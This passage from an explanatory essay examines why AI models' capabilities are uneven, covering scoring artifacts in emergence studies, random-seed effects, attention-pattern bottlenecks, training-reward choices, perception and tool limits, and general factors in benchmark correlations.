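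Multiple-choice scoring can exaggerate a change even more. Suppose a question has two options, and a model's probability for the right one rises from 48% to 52%. Its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. If every question on a test were like this, the model's accuracy would go from 0% to 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic, a well-known case of apparent emergence in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They had models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only completely correct answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same answers improved steadily as model size increased. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

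Schaeffer and colleagues also examined jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these occurred under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match with the right answer. This figure only counts where people had reported jumps, so it doesn't show that 92% of them would disappear under a different rule, or that the other 8% are genuine. Rescoring the tests gives better evidence. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

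One reply is that a smoother score can improve even when a model gets no better at picking the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives an example using a test with four options, each right equally often. A model that always puts 100% on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on each option gets 0.75. Lower is better, but neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A gradual improvement in the Brier score might therefore be partly due to models spreading probability more evenly across the options.

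The same study found that models stayed at chance level on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, until their training loss fell below a threshold. This remained true when the researchers used the Brier score or measured the probability of the right option. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also lists tasks that still show jumps when scored differently, including modular arithmetic and translation from French into English. The scoring argument therefore explains some of the best-known jumps but not all of them.

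A jump created by the scoring can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with four of its five digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues' result mainly helps forecasters, who may be able to predict the ability if they also measure partial success.

### Training the same model many times

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained hundreds that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. In their main experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

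At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with some models doing well, others doing badly, and few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models and their accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Suppose, for example, that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But anyone who trains only one model of each size will see scores of either 5% or 90%, and may conclude that the ability appears at a particular size. Another researcher using different random seeds may find that it appears at a different size.

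There was also a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded. No one-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some suddenly did well. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for learning the skill.

The results still fell into two groups when the researchers measured the model's loss on the token it predicted worst in each answer. This loss changes continuously, so harsh scoring alone does not explain the two groups.

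Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they retrained part of an existing one. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values, then trained the model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near 0% and others scored 25%, the level expected from guessing, or higher. When the share was above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. A larger version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so consistently when the share was only 10%.

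A score near 0% on a test with four options means the model usually fails to give a valid answer. The jump in this experiment therefore came mostly from the models learning to answer in the right format, with little change in what they knew. The experiment is good evidence that chance can decide whether a model shows an ability, but weak evidence about how models acquire knowledge.

In another experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The general rule moves the verb of the main clause, so "The unicorn that can sing does move" becomes "Does the unicorn that can sing move?". The other rule, a heuristic, relies on word order and would wrongly move "can". On sentences where the rules give different answers, most models with six layers followed the general rule every time, but some followed the heuristic every time. Models with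 three layers mostly got around 70% right and followed neither rule consistently.

In this case, whether a model relied on a heuristic depended partly on chance. A forecaster could know a model's size and training data and still not know which rule it had learned. The average loss might not reveal the rule either, because Zhao and colleagues found that training losses across seeds formed a continuous spread, without separate groups.

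### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

If chance decides which models gain an ability, the models that gain it must differ internally from those that don't. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks were simple, such as copying a string of numbers, continuing a numbered list, or choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

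All ten models at each of the two largest sizes solved the copying task, while some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, describes a model with 410 million parameters whose probability for the right token stayed near zero for most of training and then quickly rose to about 0.6. Probability is continuous, so a scoring threshold cannot explain this jump.

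The sudden gain came when certain attention heads learned to attend to the right tokens. Copying a string requires one kind of head to attend to the previous token and another to attend to the place where the same sequence occurred earlier. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text.

To test whether the attention patterns caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first saved copy of a model that could do the task with the copy saved just before it, usually 1,000 training steps earlier. They gave both copies the same prompt and made some of the older copy's attention heads attend to the same places as those heads did in the newer copy. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the gain.

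This is better evidence than we would get from copying the activity of late neurons, which may amount to copying the answer. The researchers transferred only each head's attention pattern, so the older copy had to do the rest with what it had already learned. But they chose the heads that helped most on the same prompt, which favours a positive result. The experiment also shows only what was missing just before the jump, and the model may have spent most of its training learning the other parts.

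The jumps may also be less sharp for a whole task than for a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model could learn different examples of the copying task at different times, so its average score might rise more gradually. The important heads for different examples had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.05 for random heads, but many were still specific to one example.

Artificial tasks suggest why learning where to look is hard. In one, each digit of the answer depended on three of 16 input digits, which can be chosen in 560 ways. When the researchers varied how many digits mattered, the task was hardest for models at about half. That is where there are the most combinations (12,870 for eight digits), as we would expect if the models were searching through possible patterns. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right digits, the long period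 without progress disappeared.

Adding more attention heads usually helped more than making each head larger, and the plain-language account compares heads to lottery tickets. If each head had a 2% chance of finding the right pattern during training, the chance that at least one head would find it would be 15% with eight heads and 73% with 64. These percentages are invented, but they show how a larger model could be more likely to gain an ability without any particular size being necessary.

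Wang and colleagues seem to contradict this, because the tokens they compared improved at similar times in all three training runs. But their model was larger, with 1.5 billion parameters, and they looked at ordinary text rather than tasks that depend on finding a rare pattern. Both results could be right if chance mainly affects abilities that few attention heads can support. Testing the same tasks on larger models with many seeds would settle the question, but it would be expensive.

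### Progress before the jump

A model can also learn useful parts of a method before its answers improve. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition. In six of them, loss fell slowly or hardly at all over a wide range of computing budgets, then dropped quickly. During the slow phase of addition, a probe could read the carries from the model's internal activity increasingly well, although the answers hardly improved.

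Removing information about carries from a model that had mastered 16-digit binary addition raised its loss from almost zero to 0.03, while removing random information had no such effect, so the carries mattered to the finished method. They may not have played the same role earlier, since many of these early signals faded after the jump. The models had possibly found another way to represent the same information.

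The rotation circuit for modular addition also formed well before accuracy on new sums rose. In both cases, someone who watched only the answers would have missed most of the learning.

### What a patchwork needs in order to jump

The arithmetic heuristics in Pythia-6.9B built up gradually over training, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden gain in arithmetic. The model can still go from wrong to right abruptly on a single sum, when it starts to rate the right answer above every wrong one. But this happens at different times for different sums, so accuracy over thousands of sums should rise smoothly. A patchwork alone should therefore produce gradual gains, and explaining a jump requires some other factor.

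A patchwork could produce a sudden jump if many of its heuristics depend on a shared part. In Llama3-8B, for example, the same three attention heads supply the numbers and the operator for all four arithmetic operations. If the model had already learned the heuristics but one of these heads did not yet work, learning the missing attention pattern could let it solve many more problems at once.

This would only work if the rules could form before the heads, and it isn't clear how they would. Training strengthens a rule when it helps produce right answers, and a rule for adding two numbers can't help much until both numbers reach it. The heads might therefore have to form first, and the rules build up gradually afterwards. Pythia-6.9B's heuristics haven't been traced from early enough in training to settle this. Researchers could apply Baherwani and colleagues' method to copies of the model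 from earlier in training, to see whether inserting the heads' attention patterns corrects many sums at once or has little effect.

A chain of steps or a scoring threshold makes gradual improvement look like a jump without any such coincidence. This happens whether the improvement comes from new heuristics or from a general algorithm whose steps become more reliable, so these jumps are not evidence for either mechanism. The grammar experiment suggests that some jumps occur when a model replaces a heuristic with a general rule, so a sudden gain can be a sign that a model has stopped relying on a patchwork.

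Researchers can often distinguish these causes if they have the right data. Giving partial credit should smooth out a jump that comes from the scoring. If a chain of steps explains the jump, the success rates of the steps, tested separately, should multiply to roughly the success rate of the whole task. Researchers need saved copies of the model from before and after the jump to identify a missing shared part, and several training runs to identify an effect of chance. Usually only the developer of a commercial model has either. Outsiders could therefore check how much of GPT-6 Astra's sudden gain on the ARC-AGI-3 games depends on scoring, but not whether a second training run would have produced the same gain.

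## What else could make capabilities uneven?

According to the patchwork explanation, capabilities are uneven because of how a model computes its answers. They could also be uneven because of what developers train a model to do, what it can perceive, or which tools it has. Some of these explanations compete with the patchwork explanation, while others would explain why a patchwork works better on some tasks than on others.

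### Tasks that a computer can check

In *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, Karpathy argues that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. For reinforcement learning to work well, the model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. Programming meets all three conditions, because a computer can test thousands of versions of a program. Nobody can replay the next five years to see which advice on a company's strategy was best, so giving such advice meets none of them. Models have to learn such tasks by imitating text or generalising from other tasks, and Karpathy expects progress on them to be slower.

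In a talk a few months later, Karpathy (2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*) added a second factor, what AI companies choose to train on. He attributes GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the training set. Some people had taken the improvement as a sign of general progress. A computer can check chess moves equally well for either model, so the example supports the second factor rather than the first. We could only tell how much of the gain came from the extra data by training a version of GPT-4 without it.

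Karpathy's experience with programming supports the first factor better. Models wrote code that worked but was often bloated and repetitive, and they could not simplify a small program even when Karpathy asked repeatedly. Tests can check whether code works more easily than whether it is elegant, and Karpathy suspects that training includes no good reward for elegance.

An explanation that combines these two factors is hard to refute. Karpathy also says that almost anything can be made checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of AI models judge an essay. If a model is weak at a task that is easy to check, a defender of the explanation can reply that no company trained it on that task. The explanation makes predictions only if someone rates tasks on both factors before testing the model.

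### Does training on maths help only maths?

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested part of the argument in a controlled experiment. They gave copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, the same amount of reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a program to check its final answers. They trained another on open-ended conversation, using a reward model (a separate model trained on human preferences) to score its replies.

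| Test | Before | Maths with a checker | Conversation with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Conversation training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, except on the hardest problems. Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although its prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation considerably, but much less than conversation training did. More checkable data did not close that gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, also with a checker, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

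These results support Karpathy's claim that hard-to-check qualities lag behind when the reward ignores them. They also count against the idea that a model improves only at what it practises. Both the prompts and the reward mattered. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics prompts but replaced the checker with the reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 29.9 to 34.3, far short of 61.2.

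An AI model judged the conversations, and a different judge gave lower scores but the same ranking. A more serious limitation is that each run took only about three hours on eight processors. With just 1,000 conversation prompts, the model made more than half of its gain on MATH500, so training may mostly have brought out abilities it already had. Much longer training on mathematics could still produce the peaks Karpathy describes.

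Even within mathematics, the fields with the most training data don't always improve the most. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to find counterexamples to false statements. The largest relative gain was in real analysis, where the score doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, although the field made up only 6.7% of the training set. Doubling a score is easier from a low starting point, but a model that learned each field separately would be unlikely to show this pattern.

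A network can still learn some parts of a task and not others because of what training rewards. In Tsiokos's board game, training made the one total the network needed much easier for a probe to read from the network's activity. The other four totals became harder to read, with the probe's accuracy falling from about 30% to between 5% and 10%. In another version of the game, the network needed all five totals, and after training the probe could read each one at least 88% of the time.

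### Gaps between known answers

A model could also be uneven because its knowledge has gaps, as in Gans's comparison with a bridge on unevenly spaced pylons. Gans assumes that the right answers change along a line of questions like a random walk, so that neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. If the nearest points with known answers are at *a* and *b*, the model's expected squared error on a question at *x* is

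σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at each known point and largest in the middle of the gap. In a gap of length 8, it rises from 0.875 at a distance of 1 from a known point to 2 in the middle. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5. The average error within a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

If the known points fall at random with an average density of λ, the average gap has length 1/λ. But long gaps take up more of the line, so the gap containing a randomly chosen question has an average length of 2/λ. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the average error within a gap of length 1/λ.

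The mathematics follows from the assumptions, but Gans does not test those assumptions on a real model. Random gaps would not explain why whole domains lag, as computer use did in 2025. Explaining that would require the density to vary between domains, which Gans mentions as a possible extension.

The theory also has trouble explaining why rewording a question can change how well a model answers it. Gans measures the distance between two questions by how much their right answers are likely to differ. Rewording a question leaves its right answer unchanged, so both versions should be at the same point and have the same expected error. But models often do much better on one version than the other. A defender could instead measure distance by how the model represents the questions, but would then have to explain why the model represents equivalent questions so differently.

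Experiments with the board game suggest that coverage is only part of the cause. Extra training on the borderline boards that Tsiokos's networks tended to misread did not consistently help, but connecting a computed total to the prediction did, using exactly the same training data. Training on the same boards, but with exact probabilities instead of randomly drawn outcomes, reduced the number of misread boards from 58 to 2 in one network and from 328 to 1 in another, but increased it from 87 to 149 in the third.

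### Competition for training effort

Abilities may also compete for a limited amount of training. Each training step changes a model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its loss, which may improve some abilities much more than others. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, define the share of a step's effort that goes to ability *i* as

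Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

Here Cᵢ is the model's score on the ability, ∇Cᵢ is the direction in which that score rises fastest, and *g* is the gradient of the loss. An ability's share is larger when the training step lines up more closely with ∇Cᵢ.

The numerator of this fraction is also, apart from the step size, the expected change in the ability. So within a single step, uneven shares mean uneven gains by definition. To extend the result to a whole training run, Shu and Wei assume that no step harms any ability and that a unit of effort always produces a gain between fixed limits α and β. They then state a theorem that the variance of the gains is at least α² times the variance of the effort, minus a small error term.

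The proof uses only the lower limit on each gain, which is not enough. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. One ability receives one unit of effort early in training, when a unit produces a gain of 2. Another receives two units later, when each unit produces a gain of 1. Both abilities gain 2, so the variance of the gains is zero, but under the theorem it should be at least 0.25. The theorem holds if α equals β, but then gains are proportional to effort, and the conclusion is almost the same as the assumption.

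Shu and Wei show that, under their assumptions, total gains cannot exceed β times the total effort. They conclude that giving more effort to one ability reduces gains in the others. Strictly, the extra effort lowers only the minimum gain that the theory guarantees for the others, and the result does not cover cases where training one ability helps another. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that such help can be large.

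The theory also leads to testable predictions. For example, the distribution of effort early in training should predict later unevenness better than the model's size does, and adding a training objective for a neglected ability should revive it. Shu and Wei test none of these predictions on a trained network.

Tsiokos's experiments provide some indirect evidence. Tsiokos took three networks that computed every slot's total exactly and trained them for one more step, only on predicting the next board. They then got all the totals right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 sampled boards. When training continued to reward correct totals as well, the finished networks made at most 16 errors on 24,435 boards. Rewarding an ability can therefore preserve it, as Shu and Wei would expect, but the damage from a single step contradicts their assumption that training never harms an ability. The extra objective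 may also do some harm, because networks trained on both tasks misread 473 to 815 boards, compared with 58 to 328 for networks trained only to predict. Tsiokos did not establish whether competition between the two objectives caused either effect.

### Letters and pictures

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could count the letters in a word even though tokenisation gives it chunks of text instead of letters. The vocabulary is finite, so the model could learn the letter counts of every token and add them up. If it receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", it can add one *r*, none and two. Tokenisation, which people often blame for miscounts, therefore need not hide the answer, though this doesn't show that models actually count this way.

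Tests suggest that tokenisation is a minor cause. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and less on how the word was divided into tokens. A general procedure that sometimes makes mistakes would also fail more often when there is more to count. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that success depended mainly on a word's length in letters, and that the number of tokens made a significant difference only for words of five or six letters.

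*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested how accurately models count items in a list. Every model was 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate with random strings than with ordinary words, although the strings had about four times as many tokens. One Qwen model answered 12 in 85% of cases when the list had 11 items of several words each. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Gemma and Qwen models usually answered 1 however many times a letter occurred. These repeated answers look like the product of heuristics, so a patchwork of heuristics may explain some errors that people attribute to tokenisation. A model might also default to one answer when nothing in the question favours another number.

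Poor perception is a more convincing explanation for failures with pictures. *BabyVision* (2026) found that models with excellent results on doctoral-level reasoning tests struggled with visual tasks that young children can do. In one task, the model had to find the piece that fits a gap in a hexagonal pattern. A person can compare the shapes directly, but *BabyVision* suggests that models turn them into something like a verbal description, which loses small differences in curves and edges. This remains a hypothesis, based on a qualitative look at errors.

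*HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that models share a weakness. Eight models each attempted 2,876 visual questions three times, and all eight failed every attempt on 16% of the questions overall and 61.8% of the counting questions. If the models had failed independently, each would have had to fail all three attempts on about 94% of the counting questions for this to happen. Either all of them were very bad at counting objects in pictures, or they tended to fail on the same pictures. A common cause is therefore more likely than separate random gaps in each model's knowledge.

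These weaknesses did not disappear evenly as models improved overall. GPT-6 Astra, tested later, was stronger overall than Qwen3.8-Max but worse at perceiving colours. *KidVis* (2026), a test of ten kinds of visual task for children, also found that scores did not rise in proportion to a model's number of parameters. To separate perception from reasoning, researchers could give a model an accurate written description of each picture. If it then answered correctly, that would suggest its errors came from perception.

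### Missing tools and memory

Which tasks a model does well also depends on the tools it can use. Morris and colleagues compare models without tools to people without tools, and note that calculators, search engines and code generators could substantially change the results for both. For example, when models could write programs to solve school mathematics problems, larger numbers in the problems no longer significantly lowered their accuracy.

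Memory can matter just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the testing software preserved its hidden reasoning. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so the lower score did not come from a general inability to play the games. Comparisons between two products are much less clean. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's observation that OpenAI's free voice mode made silly mistakes while its paid coding model restructured whole programs, but part of that contrast exists only because people were using different models.

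Tools can also make a model's capabilities more uneven. Giving a model a program that multiplies perfectly widens the gap between its arithmetic and its judgement of poetry. Whether a tool reduces unevenness depends on whether it helps with a weakness or adds to a strength.

### Uneven compared with whom?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric", because their index measures how much a model differs from people. People's abilities are uneven too. Most adults recognise a face instantly but cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, while a pocket calculator can do the multiplication but cannot recognise a face. Karpathy similarly compares models to ghosts rather than animals. Evolution shaped human abilities, whereas training data and rewards shaped those of models, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

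This objection resolves part of the puzzle. We don't need a faulty mechanism to explain why a model might be better at research mathematics than at reading a clock, even though people find reading a clock easier.

But some unevenness does not depend on comparing models with people. Llama-3.2-1B multiplied much better in code than in symbols, although the two versions of each problem were logically equivalent and had the same answer. Such comparisons are therefore better evidence about a model's mechanism than a list of tasks that are harder for it than for people.

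### Causes at different levels

Training data and a patchwork of heuristics can both be causes of the same failure. In an example from Karpathy, a model advises someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Its training text may contain many short journeys that people should walk and very few in which they need to bring the car. From this text, the model could have learned a strong rule that links short distances to walking and a weak one that links car washes to cars, and these rules could be the immediate cause of the bad advice. Evidence about the training text would not count against this explanation, because it would show why the model has those rules.

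Karpathy's explanation complements the patchwork explanation in such cases. Shu and Wei's theory does too, if training effort determines which rules become strong. Poor perception is an alternative explanation, because a model can misjudge a picture even if it reasons perfectly about what it perceives. Gans's theory is also an alternative, to the extent that it explains unevenness by gaps alone, without competing rules.

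A model that relied only on general algorithms could also be jagged. If it had learned one for addition but none for multiplication, it would do well on all sums and badly on all products. The small network that adds by rotation is an extreme case, because it adds almost perfectly and can do nothing else. Uneven training could easily make a model jagged in this way.

A patchwork better explains unevenness within a single task. A general algorithm should work for all versions of a multiplication problem, apart from occasional slips. If a model fails mainly when the problem is written in symbols, it may be using different rules for different formats. Or it may have a general method that doesn't reliably receive its inputs because of faulty routing.

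To connect these levels of explanation, researchers would have to change the training data and then examine the model's mechanism. They could train one copy of a model on extra text about journeys that require a car, and check whether new rules appear among its neurons. If the extra text fixed the error and switching off the new rules brought it back, the experiment would show both where the error came from and how it worked.

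### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations in four cases and gives evidence where it exists. "Open" marks a prediction that none of the studies above tests, and a dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Explanation | More data in one domain | Same problem reworded | Tool added | Larger model, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic patchwork | Gains mainly on similar inputs. Open | Accuracy can change sharply. Llama-3.2-1B: 21% in symbols, 73% in code | Gains where the tool replaces the rules. Larger numbers did no significant harm once models wrote programs | Gains overall, but losses where rules compete. GPT-2 XL did worse on three brackets than smaller GPT-2 models |
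| Choice of training tasks (Karpathy) | Gains mainly in that domain. Yin and colleagues: true of conversation, hardly true of maths | – | – | Similar strengths and weaknesses. Yin and colleagues: same pattern with 4 and 8 billion parameters |
| Gaps in knowledge (Gans) | Gains only near the new data. Maths training also improved programming | No change. The Llama-3.2-1B result contradicts this | Gains if a search tool fills the gaps. Open | Smaller errors everywhere. The GPT-2 XL result contradicts this |
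| Competition for effort (Shu and Wei) | Gains there, at a cost to abilities that share little with it. Open for language models | – | – | Unevenness remains if the training objective stays narrow. Open |
| Poor input | Little gain if the input lacks the detail. Open | No change unless the input becomes easier or harder to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro: 99% with horizontal text, 65% with vertical | Gains from a tool that measures the input. Open | Little gain. *KidVis* fits, but its models differed in more than size |
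| Missing tools or memory | Little gain. Open | Little change. Open | Large gain. GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% to 99.9% with its reasoning preserved | – |

Rewording a prompt is the best way to distinguish these explanations, because it changes neither the model nor its training. The result for Llama-3.2-1B fits a patchwork of heuristics and is hard to explain by gaps in knowledge alone. But the model could still have a general method that it fails to apply to some prompts, and it is tiny by current standards.

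Adding training data in one domain could help show whether a model uses a patchwork of heuristics or a general algorithm, but the existing experiment cannot, because Yin and colleagues measured only the models' scores. Mathematics training may have helped with programming because both use a general method, or because it strengthened many small rules that both tasks share.

The evidence on model size is the least reliable. The GPT-2 models are a fair comparison because OpenAI trained them on the same text, but they are old and the result covers only one task. Newer commercial models rarely differ only in size, so a weakness that persists from one model to the next could have any of the causes in the table.

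## If skills are separate, why do benchmark scores rise together?

Although models' abilities are uneven, a model that scores well on mathematics benchmarks usually scores well on programming and science benchmarks too. This is a serious objection to the patchwork explanation, because if a model were a collection of unrelated rules, its score in mathematics would reveal little about its score in programming.

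Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

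### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model *m* has a capability C_m, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit above it should score 88%.

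A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Despite the gaps, the program can compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it includes only models with at least four benchmark scores.

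The method assumes that one number describes everything a model can do, so two models with the same number should score the same as each other on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and chose it for simplicity. The method would produce a number for every model even if skills were completely unrelated, so the existence of the index is not evidence of a general ability.

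The evidence is how closely the single number reproduces the scores, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, which is easier than predicting new ones.

The formula's errors also vary by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index with one number per model can't represent these differences, so GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could score about the same on it but differ by 17 points on Epoch's own work.

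### How much one factor explains

Researchers measure how much scores move together by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If this sum accounts for much of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, they call it a general factor.

Several recent analyses found that a single factor accounts for much of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) puts its share at about half. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics,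 programming and science. Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as the typical range for people's scores on mental tests.

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, one factor explains a share of

(1 + (K − 1) r) / K

If the correlation between benchmarks is 0.5, the first factor explains 60% of the variance across five benchmarks but only 52.5% across twenty. With no correlation, each of five factors would still explain 20%. Krakauer's 90% is far more than a small set of tests would produce by itself, since it implies an average correlation of nearly 0.9.

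The choice of benchmarks also affects the figure. Epoch used only benchmarks created since 2023 and had to estimate missing scores from the most similar models. Its lower figure may reflect newer and more varied tests, or more noise.

### What the second factor captures

Epoch found one more dimension, though its statistical significance was borderline. Models rank high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics, relative to their general level. Epoch named the dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest-ranked models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A similar contrast persisted in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering.

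Krakauer's second factor, which explained about 7% of the variation, instead separated school mathematics and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and advanced science. The second factor therefore depends heavily on which tests researchers include.

Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor hides. But arithmetic alone produces almost the same average. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, such as competition mathematics and advanced science (0.59), are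 better evidence of specialisation.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training a small model on mathematics also raised its programming score by 24 points, which is evidence for the deep world.

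Both results make sense if different tasks share some, but not all, of their rules. Psychologists worked out the consequences of that idea a century ago, in a dispute about human intelligence.

### Thomson's dice

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability as the cause. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) used dice to show that these correlations could arise without a general ability.

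Thomson imagined ten tests and made each score the total of a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 counted towards between two and five tests, so no die affected all ten. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and have *s* of them in common, their expected correlation is

r = s / √(n₁n₂)

Two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson and some students then threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The scores passed Spearman's statistical test for a general factor, although Thomson had built the tests without one.

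Thomson had arranged these overlaps on purpose, but in a later version of the theory they come about by chance. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the derivation. Suppose the mind contains *N* small units, and two tests draw at random on shares p₁ and p₂ of them. On average, they will have p₁p₂N units in common, so their expected correlation is

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

For example, if there are 1,000 units and two tests use shares of 0.5 and 0.4, the tests have about 200 units in common, and their scores correlate at √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.45. Many such tests would produce a general factor, even if hardly any unit were used in all of them.

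The units could equally be a model's heuristics. A general factor is therefore compatible with a patchwork, as long as different benchmarks draw on many of the same heuristics. Heuristics for reading a question or following an answer format, for example, could help on almost any benchmark.

But chance overlap probably doesn't fully explain why AI models' benchmark scores rise together. If two tests draw on equally large shares of what a model has learned, the formula gives a correlation equal to that share. To reach Epoch's median correlation of 0.73, each benchmark would have to use about 73% of what the model has learned. Narrow rules can hardly be that widely useful, since a neuron for sums that end in 8 won't help with a question about law. But the overlap doesn't have to be random. Two benchmarks that each use only 5% of a model's rules would also correlate at 0.73 if they shared 73%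 of those rules.

Tredoux objects more fundamentally that Thomson's theory only restates Spearman's, because a unit that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability. In Spearman's theory, the correlation between two tests is the product of how strongly each depends on the general factor. Thomson's formula, √(p₁p₂), is likewise a product of one number for each test, √p₁ and √p₂.

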